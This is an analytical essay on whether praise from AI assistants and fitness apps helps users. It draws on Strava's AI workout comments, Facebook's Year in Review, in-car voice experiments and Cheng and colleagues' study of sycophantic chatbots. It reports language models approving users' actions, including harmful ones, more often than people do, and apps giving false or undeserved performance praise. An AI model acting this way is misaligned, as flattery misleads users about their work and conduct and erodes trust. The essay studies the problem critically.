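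False praise of this kind differs from generous interpretation. The comment on the T3 reviewer's hot run at least mentioned the slower pace before praising his adaptability. A runner can disagree with that praise and still believe that the feedback is based on how the run went, but Davidson had no reason to believe this.

A known failure also gives the athlete a rare chance to check the speaker. Take the athlete who couldn't tell whether she had the selective coach or the kind one, so that praise raised the chance of a good session to only 61%. Now suppose she has just had a session that she knows was bad, and the coach praises it. The kind coach was certain to do that and the selective one had only a 20% chance of doing it, so

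chance that the coach is the kind one = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2) ≈ 83%

The next time she is unsure about a session, the coach's praise raises the chance that it was good to only 53%. After a second compliment on an obviously bad session, the figure drops to 51%, the same as for the lavish coach, so a couple of misplaced compliments can weaken months of later praise.

This arithmetic supports half of the second view. It explains why cheerfulness after a known bad result damages credibility so much, and why an assistant might keep its credibility while using the same tone for weeks beforehand. But this explanation relies only on the first view's reasoning about information. Independent support for the second view would require evidence that an ill-fitting mood does harm even when nobody learns anything about the speaker's standards, or that users welcome praise on days when nothing has gone wrong.

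### Ordinary days

Evidence on ordinary days is mixed. Strava's comments got high approval from the users who rated them, which is consistent with people enjoying some encouragement after a normal run, but two reviewers did not enjoy it.

One was the Cycling Weekly writer with the "standout performance". He had ridden for a couple of hours one Saturday, not particularly hard, and the comment bewildered him. The other reviewed Workout Buddy, an Apple Watch feature that speaks encouragement during exercise, which Apple says is based on the current workout and the user's fitness history. In TechRadar's *I tried watchOS 26's Workout Buddy but had to turn it off*, the reviewer goes for a relaxed stroll around the neighbourhood and gets admiration fit for an athlete. This made the encouragement "feel facetious" and the praise "sycophantic".

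Neither case involved injury, illness or defeat. A defender of the second view can answer that a triumphant voice is out of place on a stroll as well as in a hospital, and the definition of tone mismatch allows this. The TechRadar reviewer also says that encouragement is important, and wonders whether a reserved British temperament is to blame. But if every unwelcome compliment counts as a mismatch, the view can no longer be wrong, and its claim that praise is fine on ordinary days comes to mean only that praise is fine when people like it.

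The reviewer also complained that if everything is an "unparalleled victory", it is hard to know how one is doing. That objection belongs to the first view. One review isn't enough to separate the two objections, because the same person had both. User studies of the WHOOP Coach and of therapy chatbots provide more direct evidence.

### Facebook's Year in Review

Software displayed cheerful messages at the wrong moment long before it could generate its own sentences. In the best-known case, from December 2014, Facebook invited users to share an automatically assembled album of their year with the default caption "It's been a great year! Thanks for being a part ..."

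Eric Meyer, a web designer and writer, had avoided making an album. His daughter Rebecca had died in June at the age of six, by some accounts on her birthday, as MPR News' *Facebook finds not everyone likes 'Year in Review' app* (2014) reported. Facebook put a preview in his feed anyway, showing Rebecca's face against a party background with the words "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" The invitation kept coming back with different festive backgrounds. He thought few people knew about the menu option that would have hidden it.

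In *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, Meyer (2014) did not think anyone had meant to hurt him. He wrote that the same words would have been wrong from a person but were "just unfortunate" from code. In a follow-up, which Quartz's *The problem with Facebook's "Year in Review"* describes, he said he didn't blame the designers for the code's lack of empathy. Although the album worked for most people, he criticized their idea of the user as "the happy, upbeat, good-life user".

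The technical cause was simple. As PBS's *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* (2014) explained, Facebook chose posts by how much response they had received. A photograph of a child who has died may gather a great many likes from people offering sympathy. Meyer recognised how hard it was for a program to work out whether a popular picture was hilarious or heartbreaking, and he didn't ask Facebook to solve that problem. He proposed two changes that avoided it:

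- Facebook shouldn't put a picture in the preview until it knew that the user wanted to look back at the year.
- It should ask whether the user would like a preview. Anyone who declined could choose between being asked again later and never being asked again, and Facebook should respect the choice.

His broader advice to designers, which he called "empathetic design", was to think about failures and worst cases from the start. In practice, this means testing a design with people who are bereaved, ill or newly divorced before releasing it to everyone. A company could apply this to workout comments quite cheaply by giving the system notes about crashes, fevers and last-place finishes and reading the comments it writes.

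Designers can't tell which tone someone would want just from knowing what has happened to them, which is a good argument for asking. Several readers who commented under Meyer's essay had also seen pictures of parents who had recently died, and most of them found it painful. But one, whose album began and ended with pictures of a late father, was startled and hurt, and then posted the album to share what the year had really been like.

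Meyer's essay also makes the Strava comment look worse. One of his readers suggested searching the replies under each photograph for words such as "condolences", which was about as much as a simple program could do in 2014. Ten years later, a language model detected the accident in Consing's note, which is the kind of problem Meyer considered so hard. Its comment included concern, but also congratulations. Better detection evidently doesn't help much if the designers haven't allowed for a response without praise. A related suggestion from the5krunner was that Strava should stop commenting on workouts when it has nothing interesting to say.

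### The car-voice experiment

None of these cases shows that a cheerful tone alone harms anyone. Showing that would require an experiment that changes the tone but keeps the words the same. Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher who studied how people respond to computers, ran one with colleagues at Stanford and Toyota. *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State* (Jonsson, Nass and colleagues, 2005) gives the fuller account, and a second paper from the same year appears to describe the same experiment.

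The researchers recruited 40 adults through a temporary employment agency, who had all held a driving licence for more than five years. Each person first watched 37 very short film and television clips, which were happy for half of the participants and sad or disturbing for the other half. The clips had the intended effect. On a five-point scale of how upset they were, participants who saw the sad or disturbing clips averaged 3.40, and those who saw the happy ones averaged 1.64.

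They then drove a set course in a PlayStation 2 game, with pedals and a steering wheel, in front of a large projection. As they drove, they heard 36 remarks in a recorded woman's voice, introduced as Chris, a "Virtual Passenger". The remarks included a question about how the driver thought the car was performing and a comment that the lighthouse was a favourite part of the route. The researchers randomly assigned half of the happy drivers and half of the upset ones to hear the remarks in an energetic, happy voice, and the rest to hear the same words in a subdued, sad one. They counted accidents from video recordings.

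Drivers whose mood matched the voice had less than half as many accidents on average as those whose mood didn't. They also talked to the voice more and felt more alert. Happy drivers had fewer accidents with the energetic voice and upset drivers had more, but overall it was neither better nor worse.

Boing Boing's *A Morose and Downbeat Woman is My Co-Pilot* (2010) adds that upset drivers liked the subdued voice more, enjoyed the drive more and thought the car was of higher quality. It explains that paying attention to an emotion different from one's own takes mental effort, which distracted the drivers, and that a voice that stayed cheerful whatever they felt seemed to lack empathy.

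This evidence supports the second view because the voice didn't judge anyone's driving, so the drivers couldn't have been discounting its praise. If the effect is real, a mismatch of mood is harmful in itself, apart from any loss of information.

The effect may be smaller than it sounds, though. The 40 people were split into four groups of about ten, so a few bad drivers could shift a group's average a good deal. The test statistic for accidents (F = 4.10, with 1 and 36 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of almost exactly 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. If matching made no difference at all, chance would still produce a pattern at least this strong about one time in 20.

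The two papers also present the results on attention differently. The researchers measured attention by sounding a horn 12 times and timing how quickly drivers honked back. The abstract of *Improving automotive safety by pairing driver emotion and car voice emotion* (Nass, Jonsson and colleagues, 2005) reports that the matched drivers' actual attention to the road was better. In the other paper, Jonsson and colleagues report that the difference in response times was not statistically significant.

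Applying the result to workout comments requires several further assumptions. The significance test covered the whole pattern, including happy drivers with a gloomy passenger, so it doesn't isolate upset drivers who heard a cheerful voice, the case closest to Consing's. The drivers' bad mood came from film clips, not from driving. An athlete's disappointment is about what the app comments on, which might make a mismatch more grating or easier to forgive. Drivers also had to cope with the voice while steering, whereas a runner reads a Strava comment after the run. The distraction would matter more for Workout Buddy, which talks during exercise.

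*Improving driver emotions with affective strategies*, a later simulator study, supports the same conclusion. The researchers made 60 drivers either sad or angry, then compared four in-car responses: coloured lighting, a visual notification, an ordinary voice assistant and an emotional voice assistant. The results favoured the emotional voice assistant.

Replacing misplaced cheer with blunt criticism can also backfire. In another of Nass's simulations, described in a magazine article from UXPA, an association of user-experience professionals, the car's voice told drivers that they weren't driving very well and needed to pay more attention. They resented it and drove worse. A second warning made their driving worse again, and when the voice finally ordered them to pull over, at least one angry driver crashed.

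Jonsson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own that suggests a middle course. Telling drivers they were performing badly had a clear benefit only when the message attributed the poor performance to the driving conditions and not to the driver. The comment on the hot run in T3 similarly attributed the slower pace to the weather, and it could have ended there.

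## Third view: flattery works even on people who know it is flattery

A runner may know that her app praises everyone and still feel better after reading its comment. The third view is that this is normal. Its supporters accept that she can't learn much about her run from unconditional praise, but point out that praise also lifts people's mood and makes them like whoever gave it. If those effects don't depend on believing the praise, users who recognize an assistant's flattery will still enjoy it and come back.

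Much of the research cited for this view supports only a weaker claim, that people enjoy undeserved praise when they haven't noticed it is undeserved. Testing the view itself requires participants who know the praise is flattery, and few experiments have them.

### A computer that couldn't judge anyone's work

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received one of three kinds of feedback. One group received what the researchers called sincere praise, which seemed to reflect how well they were doing. Another received flattery and knew that it had nothing to do with their performance. A third received generic feedback, for comparison. Nass and Yen's later popular book, *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, explains that the researchers had told people the flattering computer had no means of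 evaluating them.

The flattered people reported a better mood than the people who got generic feedback, thought they had performed better, enjoyed the interaction more and liked the computer more. Their answers resembled those of the people who got sincere praise. They considered the flattering computer as smart as the one that seemed to be judging their work.

The first view has the most trouble explaining why these people rated their own performance more highly. By Bayes' rule, praise from a computer they knew couldn't evaluate anyone shouldn't have affected how they rated themselves. Perhaps a good mood made them more generous about everything, including themselves, or they stopped thinking about the instructions once the task began.

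But the experiment was small. With about 14 people in each group, a comparison between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. The experiment could therefore have missed a noticeable advantage of sincere praise over flattery. The evidence that flattery did better than generic feedback is stronger than the evidence that it did as well as sincere praise.

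Neither of the praising computers ever criticized, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have preferred the flatterer to a computer that praised good work and faulted bad work. Nass and Yen still advise readers to praise others freely "regardless of accuracy", which goes well beyond the evidence.

### Automatic reactions

*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) argues that people automatically react to computers and television much as they react to other people, which could explain why they respond to praise they know is empty. The book suggests that the brain has had no reason to develop a separate response to machines, because for most of human history anything that behaved socially was a person. This explanation is a conjecture, but the book also cites 35 studies in which people applied social rules to media, often while believing it was unreasonable to do so.

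They accept that people can reason their way out of such reactions, but doing so takes effort, is hard to keep up, and tends not to happen when people are tired or distracted. A runner who has just finished a hard session is probably in a poor state to try.

In one test, people rated a computer's performance more highly when they were asked for the rating on that computer rather than on a different one, apparently out of politeness. If this still holds, the thumbs-up ratings that ChatGPT collects on its own answers will be a somewhat too generous measure of success, whether or not the answers contain flattery.

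Later experiments gave mixed results. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* summarises one in which only people with a lot of computer experience reacted to a computer's flattery as they would to a person's. Familiarity with the technology may therefore not solve the problem. *The more humanlike, the better?* (2010) reports a trivia game in which flattery was no more effective in a recorded human voice than in a synthetic one, so a plain text comment may lose little by not sounding human.

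Chiasson (2004), in *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children*, found little evidence that children respond to a computer's praise in this way. The children answered positively whether or not the program praised them, so they may have had no room to be more positive. Chiasson considers this kind of problem with the study, but also that the effect may have been too small to detect or may not exist.

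People can also be sceptical and engaged at the same time. In *How to Compliment a Human* (2023), researchers had a mirror compliment people on their appearance. Most seemed excited afterwards and keen to talk about it. One participant found it interesting that the mirror had recognised their glasses, but said the compliment had "not much value for me" because a computer can't make subjective judgments about looks. This person discounted the compliment, as the first view predicts, but was still interested in the device.

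### Whether people read a computer's praise as they read a teacher's

In *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, Mishra (2006) repeated an experiment by Wulf-Uwe Meyer's group on how praise can imply low ability, but replaced the human evaluators with computers. The computers praised or criticised people for their work on easy or hard tasks.

The participants responded to the computers' praise and blame, but they took it at "face value". They seemed unwilling to think as deeply about the computer's intentions as people do about a human evaluator's. In a later essay, *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra says that participants responded more positively to praise even for a trivial success. When they were criticized after a hard task, they also didn't seem to infer that the computer thought them capable of more, as people sometimes do with a teacher.

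So praise from software may be less likely to insult people than the same praise from a teacher. A fitness app, for example, may be less likely to offend people when it congratulates them on a ten-minute walk. But this doesn't show that flattery works on people who recognize it as flattery, because Mishra's participants apparently never asked themselves why they were being praised.

The result may also be out of date. Mishra used a basic text interface, which gave users little reason to wonder what the program thought of them. An assistant that remembers a user's last thirty runs and discusses them fluently gives them more reason. Mishra expects modern systems to be more persuasive because their praise is more sophisticated. But the more an assistant resembles a person, the more its users may look for unstated judgments in its praise, as they do with teachers.

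### A favourable reaction that survives discounting

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, marketing researchers in Hong Kong, tested in 2010 whether people can reject flattery and still be influenced by it. In one study, they gave 55 students a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store, according to *The Business of Emotion*, an article from their university, HKUST. The leaflet complimented its readers on their sense of style, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*. This praise was unconditional, since the leaflet's writer couldn't have seen what any of them was wearing, and most participants recognised it as an attempt to sell them clothes.

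The researchers measured the students' explicit attitude to the store, which was their considered opinion after they had a chance to allow for the store's motive, and their implicit attitude, which was their immediate reaction. The implicit attitude was more favourable and better predicted how likely the students said they were to shop at the store or join its club. The researchers asked about attitudes and intentions again three days later. In a summary quoted in Neuroscience Marketing's *Flattery Will Get You Somewhere*, they conclude that the implicit reaction may matter more than the considered one after a delay, and may also be more resistant to attack.

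On this view, a compliment creates a pleasant association before the reader thinks about its source. The reader then notices the motive and lowers their considered opinion, but the association remains and can still affect their choices days later, when they are no longer thinking about the motive. According to the abstract reproduced in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, flattery can have this subtle influence "even when a person has consciously corrected for it".

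Chan and Sengupta suspected that flattery works because people want to think well of themselves. They asked some participants to write about something they would like to change in their personality, and others about a trait they valued. Flattery had a stronger effect on the implicit attitudes of those who had criticised themselves and a weaker effect on those who had affirmed themselves.

This result seems to conflict with the second view, which holds that praise fails when things have gone badly. Going by the leaflet study, a runner who is disappointed in herself should be especially receptive to a compliment. But the leaflet praised the participants' taste in clothes, not the part of their personality they had just criticised. That is closer to telling someone who has just run a terrible race that she has good taste in shoes, which might cheer her up, whereas telling her that she ran superbly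 might only annoy her.

The leaflet study is still the best evidence for the third view after Fogg and Nass, because its participants knew they were reading flattery. Its main weakness is that the store didn't exist, so the researchers recorded what people said they would buy rather than what they bought.

### Why onlookers notice flattery sooner

The social psychologist Roos Vonk has studied why flattery succeeds even when it looks transparent from outside. One method is to flatter some participants while others watch. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Vonk explains that onlookers tend to notice the flattery quickly, while the person being flattered is less suspicious and usually ends up liking the flatterer.

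Vonk (2002) argues in *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* that flattery works because people want to see themselves favourably. Someone who hears that their essay is brilliant has a pleasant reason to conclude that the speaker is perceptive, while an onlooker, who gets no such pleasure, is free to ask what the speaker wants. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) add in *Too Naïve to Lead* that most people already think well of themselves, so a compliment sounds plausible and gives them little reason to examine the speaker's motives.

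In studies with 4,612 people in total, Rogers and colleagues found that observers often thought leaders who did favours for flatterers were naive. The observers may have been wrong, since a leader can recognise flattery and do the favour anyway.

This difference between onlookers and recipients weakens some of the evidence for the first view. The adults who distrusted the overpraising teacher in the experiments by Asaba and colleagues were watching children receive praise. The people who discounted a kind speaker's compliments in Yoon's study were reading about compliments on someone else's cake. Both groups may have been more sceptical than they would have been about praise for their own work. The four- and five-year-olds in Asaba's second experiment are an exception. The teachers had praised the children's own tracings, and most of the children still trusted the selective teacher more.

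Another of Nass's experiments fits the same pattern. People thought a computer that criticized was more intelligent than one that praised, but the computer seems to have been evaluating another computer, so the participants were onlookers.

Vonk also notes that onlookers become suspicious when the flatterer depends on the other person, as an employee depends on a manager. A chatbot doesn't visibly depend on its user. The company behind it may want to sell a subscription, but a compliment about a poem doesn't draw attention to that. Praise from an AI system might arouse less suspicion than the same words from a junior colleague, though none of these experiments tested this.

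### Approval from chatbots

The largest body of evidence on modern systems comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, March 2026). It covers approval of what people have done, mostly in their relationships. In a typical approving reply, the AI tells a user who feels guilty that they did what was right for them.

The researchers began by measuring how often 11 language models approve. They used three collections of text:

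- 3,027 requests for personal advice, for which they also had human replies
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict, all of them cases in which the community had decided that they were
- 6,560 statements about actions that could do harm, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

GPT-4o then classified the replies. The researchers counted only those that clearly approved or clearly disapproved, and calculated the share that approved.

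On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, a figure that appears to be in percentage points. For the advice requests, the human rate was 39%, and the models' rate was 48% higher. For the Reddit posts, the human rate was zero by design, and the models approved in 51% of cases. They also approved of 47% of the potentially harmful actions. According to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the tests date from March to August 2025, and the GPT-4o version was from before the faulty April update. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

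Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of this approval. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community that they were in the wrong. In the third, they described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table compares the answers of people who got approval with those of people who got disapproval.

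| | Written conflict, tone varied | Written conflict, source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +6% | higher | +8% |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +6% | higher | +9% |
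| Wish to return | +13% | higher | +13% |

The effects on trust and the wish to return are modest. In the live chat, the wish to return was about 0.6 of a point higher on a seven-point scale. But the effects all go in the same direction and come from large, preregistered experiments. When asked to write to the other person in the conflict, 75% of people who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

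Participants often called the approving systems "objective", "fair" or "honest". Cheng and colleagues regard this as a danger, because people who ask for advice usually want an outside view. But according to the preprint, participants used such words about as often for the disapproving system, so approval didn't make a system seem fairer than disapproval did. In the live chat, the researchers had fixed both verdicts in advance, and users had trouble noticing that either was biased.

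The experiment on tone compared a warm, casual, humanlike style with a neutral, machinelike one. Approval changed people's judgments of the conflict just as much in the neutral style, so making an assistant sound colder is unlikely to remove the problem. Approval also increased trust in the adviser's integrity, but less so in the warm style, though this difference only just reached significance. Approval and friendliness together may start to look like an attempt to please.

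In the experiment on source, the researchers told some people that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but its approval influenced them just as much. Chan and Sengupta similarly found that a lower considered opinion didn't remove the influence of flattery. But knowing that a machine wrote a reply is different from knowing that the machine would have approved of anything, and participants learned that only after the live chat. The study shows that people like approval they take to be genuine. The preprint suggests that they might like it less once they could see the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a confidant who turns out to be insincere.

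The comparison is also between approval and disapproval, with no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the preference for the approving chatbot may be dislike of a chatbot that condemned whatever the user had done. Nobody in the live chat talked to an assistant that judged each case on its merits, which is the alternative that matters for contingent praise.

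### From quarrels to runs and essays

An athlete who knows from her finishing time that she ran a bad race has evidence against an app's praise. Cheng's participants lacked such evidence because they were discussing quarrels with someone who wasn't in the chat, and a quarrel seldom produces a result that could contradict the assistant. Fogg and Nass's participants probably lacked it too, since praise alone was enough to raise their opinion of their performance. The third view implies that the athlete would want to return to the app even if its praise were obviously false, but none of these experiments tested that.

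Essays are more like quarrels than races, because a writer often can't tell how good a draft is until somebody else has read it. Unearned praise can therefore change her opinion of it more, at least until she gets a grade. The same is true of poems, business plans, and training sessions without a target pace. The effects on self-judgment in these studies should apply better to such cases than to a race.

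The size of the effects may not carry over to praise for people's work. Most people care more about whether they treated a friend decently than about whether a Tuesday run went well, and approval after a quarrel also relieves guilt. Approving of someone's conduct and praising their work are also different behaviours in the model, as Vennemeyer and colleagues found for the related case of agreement.

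A bigger gap in the evidence is that the experiments were short. Cheng's participants read one reply or had one conversation, and Chan and Sengupta's students read one leaflet and answered questions three days later. Strava can comment on every workout for years. Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI, says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. That could strengthen the effect or make the flattery too obvious to enjoy. The experiments also didn't track whether people actually returned, only whether they wanted to.

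Even if flattery keeps pleasing people, it may not help them. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a paper on measuring excessive praise by language models, a central claim of psychological research is that praise benefits people only when they see it as deserved. Fogg and Nass's results are compatible with this, since they concern people's mood and opinions and don't show that anyone got better at the task.

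Some users who saw through the praise clearly didn't enjoy it. Reeves and Nass would warn against relying on what such people say, because people are often unaware of their own social reactions to machines. But the evidence includes behaviour as well as words, since the TechRadar reviewer who found Workout Buddy's praise sycophantic also turned the feature off. A larger example is the GPT-4o update, which seemed to please the users in OpenAI's small trial but drew complaints within days of its release. People who post complaints may not be typical, but their reaction suggests that flattery can become too obvious to please.

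## Fourth view: encouragement is support, not a verdict on performance

According to the fourth view, an app's "great work" is meant to keep a beginner going or comfort someone who is upset, so it shouldn't be judged by how much information it carries. Marathon spectators offer the same kind of encouragement when they shout "looking good!" at runners who plainly don't, and runners don't complain that the shout is uninformative.

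New runners are slow and usually know it. Accurate comments on their pace give them little they can use, and their fitness in six months depends mostly on whether they keep running. Similarly, someone who writes to a chatbot in distress after failing an exam already knows the result and isn't asking for another assessment. Some Reddit users say they value validation from chatbots.

This view is a stronger claim than the third, which is only that praise pleases people. Support is supposed to help people, so defenders of this view need evidence that those who get steady encouragement feel or do better afterwards.

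### Acceptance without approval

Defenders of this view can draw on the American psychologist Carl Rogers, who founded client-centred therapy. His paper *The Necessary and Sufficient Conditions of Therapeutic Personality Change* (1957) lists six conditions for successful therapy. One is that the therapist feels "unconditional positive regard" for the client. The therapist warmly accepts every part of the client's experience, including fearful and defensive feelings as fully as confident ones, with no feeling of "I like you only if you are thus and so".

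Rogers contrasted this with an attitude that judges the client good in some ways and bad in others. "Great work" is a favourable judgment of that kind. In *On Becoming a Person* (1961), he argued that favourable judgments are as threatening as unfavourable ones in the long run, because anyone who tells you that you are good also claims the right to tell you that you are bad. An assistant that praises every run is therefore not doing what Rogers recommended, even though both are called "unconditional".

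Accepting a person doesn't require approving of everything they do. In a 1959 chapter on his theory, Rogers wrote that a parent can prize a child without valuing all of the child's behaviour equally. He imagined a parent who tells a child that he is loved and that hitting his baby brother must feel satisfying, but still doesn't allow the hitting.

That chapter also contains a good argument against making warmth depend on results. Children who get affection only for behaving well learn to value themselves by the same rule, which Rogers called a condition of worth. They may then deny experiences that don't fit it. A runner whose app sends warm messages only after fast runs might learn a milder form of the rule and stop uploading slow ones.

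Suppose a beginner planned three easy runs this week, managed one, and ran it so hard that her shin hurts. An assistant could approve of everything:

> Amazing effort this week! You smashed that run. Keep up the great work!

Or it could accept her without approving of the run:

> You did one of your three runs this week. That happens to a lot of people when they start, and we can change the plan. You ran much faster than planned, which may be why your shin hurts, so I'd wait until it settles before running again. What got in the way of the other two?

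The second message contains no praise. It treats the missed runs as ordinary, expresses concern about her shin and tells her that she ran too fast. If she had done all three runs at the right pace, the tone could have stayed the same while the remarks about her running changed. A message can therefore be unconditionally warm and still informative.

A language model can write the second message, but Rogers also required the therapist to feel the acceptance and not put on a front, and the client to perceive it. Software can perhaps meet the last requirement, but experiments would have to show whether that is enough to help anyone.

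### The Bloom trial

In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested a coaching app on 54 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned 26 to a version with Beebo, a GPT-4o chatbot that planned each week's exercise with the user and reviewed it afterwards. The other 28 used a version without a language model, which had menus for making plans and sent notifications written from templates. In both versions, a flower on the phone's lock screen grew as the user completed planned activities. Most participants had exercised little before the trial, like the beginners whom defenders of encouragement have in mind.

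Beebo was friendly throughout but didn't praise everything. The researchers designed it to praise users who had completed the weekly plan they had agreed to. With users who hadn't, it reviewed their motivation and obstacles, then suggested changes such as easier activities or different times. Its morning messages could also celebrate a rest day, which Strava's feature can't do. Because Beebo's praise was conditional, a good result for Bloom would support steady warmth but provide little evidence for unconditional praise.

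In interviews, many participants described the warmth as helpful. One, who was recovering from a car accident, said Beebo "made it okay" to have done only part of what they had intended. Another came to see a bad day as fine "because I have another day". A third credited "a cumulative effect of persistent positivity", while noting that it might not come from a real person. The finding on self-compassion after missed goals comes from interviews like these, since no questionnaire measured it.

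The table compares the two groups. The first four rows show the average change in survey scores between the start and end of the trial.

| | With Beebo | Without a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that their activity benefits their health | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Satisfaction with their activity level | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Enjoyment of physical activity | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Confidence that they can exercise regularly | 0.0 | 0.0 |
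| Share active for at least 150 minutes a week | 31% before, 74% during | 41% before, 71% during |

Beebo's users spoke more about enjoying exercise, but the groups hardly differed on the enjoyment scale. Jörke and colleagues ran no significance tests on the surveys because they had collected many measures without firm predictions, so even the larger differences are only suggestive. Confidence didn't change in either group, which fits poorly with the fourth view because encouragement is largely meant to build confidence.

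Beebo's group showed no clear advantage in measured activity either. Participants overall walked 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the trial. The increase was 692 steps smaller in Beebo's group, but with a standard error of 432, the plausible range for the difference is from about 1,500 fewer steps to about 150 more. Activity in Beebo's group seemed to hold up better from week to week, though this too could easily be chance. Jörke and colleagues suggest that the changes in outlook may come before lasting changes in behaviour. That is plausible, but four weeks is too short to show whether beginners stay active.

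The trial also can't isolate the effect of tone, because Beebo's users got better planning help and personalised summaries along with the kindness. Participants mostly credited the weekly plans, the flower and the notifications, rather than the chat, with keeping them on track. A few wanted less gentleness. One complained that Beebo accepted whatever they proposed, which "no trainer worth their fee" would do, and another felt it was talking them out of exercising.

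### Shame among users of fitness apps

Designers have some reason to prefer too much kindness to too little. For *Living well?*, Sheen, Porter and colleagues (2025) collected 58,881 posts on X about five of the highest-earning fitness apps. They kept the 13,799 that contained mostly negative words according to a standard word list, used software to sort these into topics, and read 20 typical posts on each topic. One of the five themes they found was shame, irritation and lost motivation.

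In one post, a user didn't want to record dinner because they were ashamed of eating Domino's. Another user was three days short of a 100-day logging streak when one missed day reset the count. A third was disappointed to see no change after one day of exercise and careful eating, and went back to eating biscuit spread from the jar.

The user who ate Domino's felt ashamed after the app sent a routine reminder that contained no criticism. If a neutral reminder can have that effect, a designer may reasonably worry about telling someone that a run was poor. A user who feels judged may also avoid recording bad days or give up altogether, and then even the best advice no longer reaches them. Undeserved praise seems much safer, at least in the short term.

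But the study doesn't show how common shame is. The filter for negative words selected about 23% of the posts, but a negative post doesn't necessarily express shame, and the filter could count "loss" as negative even in a cheerful post. Many of the negative posts were jokes. Over 60% concerned MyFitnessPal, an app used mainly to count calories, and only 16% concerned Strava. In February 2023, X closed the data access that the researchers used, so the posts predate Strava's AI comments by more than a year.

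The study also doesn't show that praise would have helped. Unreachable targets, nagging and lost streaks upset the users, and Sheen and colleagues recommend putting well-being ahead of rigid numerical goals. An app could address some of these problems without praising users, for example by no longer resetting streaks to zero.

### The makers' defence

Strava says its comments are for novices. Its product chief told Schwartz this in the week of the launch, and a spokesperson repeated it in Digitpatrox's *The unbearable obviousness of AI fitness summaries*, a column by a reviewer of wearable devices. T3's reviewer called the upbeat tone "perfect for beginners", and even Cycling Weekly's unimpressed writer thought the feature might suit people new to exercise. But Strava's launch release promoted it as helpful for athletes "of all levels, from beginner to advanced", so the company can't easily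 dismiss experienced athletes' complaints as coming from the wrong audience.

The spokesperson also repeated Strava's approval figure, about 80% "of those opting in to give feedback". That figure depends on who opts in. Suppose 1,000 users see a comment and half find it helpful. If 8% of the satisfied users leave a rating but only 2% of the others do, Strava receives 40 good ratings and 10 bad ones, which makes 80%. Annoyed users could instead be more likely to respond, in which case the true figure would be higher than 80%.

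Oura, which makes a health-tracking ring, told the columnist that 60% of users consult its own chatbot, Oura Advisor, several times a week and 20% consult it daily. It also said that 60% of users say the chatbot has helped them understand measurements or health concepts they had found confusing. The columnist doesn't say how Oura chose the people it asked.

Neither company's figures separate beginners from other users or show whether anyone kept exercising because of the encouragement. Oura's last figure is about understanding, so it is evidence that people value the chatbot for its information. To support the fourth view, it would have to show that they value the encouragement.

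The columnist's own experience suggests that the defence is also weaker for beginners, who may need encouragement most but are least able to tell when it is misplaced. On only the second run of the year, in humid heat, the columnist tripled the usual distance, then fell and cut a hand and both knees. Strava's comment described an intense run with an effort "well above your typical range". The columnist knew that running so far had been dangerous, but a novice could easily have read the comment as congratulation. The columnist would have preferred a comment that acknowledged the steady pace and warned about building up distance too quickly after a break, criticism that few people would find humiliating.

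### Whether "great work" can be support alone

A marathon runner hears "looking good!" as support because she knows the spectator has watched her for a few seconds and shouts much the same thing to everyone. An app's comment arrives after the run, beside charts of her pace and heart rate, and often refers to them. One comment T3 received included the words "Great job maintaining a strong pace", which is a claim about the pace that can be false.

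Strava also presents the comments as assessment. Its spokesperson told Cycling Weekly that, besides being motivating, they offer "analysis" and help users understand "their performance and historical progress". So the company can't convincingly defend a wrong comment as friendly encouragement. When the feature credited a rider with a "personal best average speed" on a slower ride than usual, it gave him false information.

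In the experiments by Asaba and colleagues, most adults recognised the overpraising teacher's praise as kindness, but they had just watched that teacher praise bad work. A new user of an app hasn't seen how it responds to bad runs, and may not yet know which of her own runs were bad. She is likely to take the first few compliments at face value, and the makers say that is when she needs them most.

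Telling people that praise isn't a verdict may not stop them from treating it as one. Fogg and Nass's participants rated their own performance more highly after praise from a computer that they knew couldn't judge it. This result supports the third view and counts against the fourth. The experiment was small, but it is the closest test of this point in the literature.

The fourth view is most convincing when turning up is the achievement. After somebody's first run in ten years, "great work" can mean that it was good to go out at all, which is true and which the app can verify from its data. By the thirtieth run, the same words beneath a pace chart are more likely to sound like a comment on the pace.

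Designers could avoid the ambiguity by writing what they mean. "Good to see you out again" encourages the runner without making any claim about how the run went. An app could show such a line apart from the charts and keep words like "strong" and "standout" for runs that deserve them. A company could test the fourth view by giving half of its new users this wording and the rest the usual praise. If encouragement is all that people want from "great work", the two groups should be about equally satisfied and equally likely to keep running. If the first group is less satisfied, some of the pleasure of the usual praise must have come from being told that they had run well.

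## Is the problem repetition or poor fit? What user studies found

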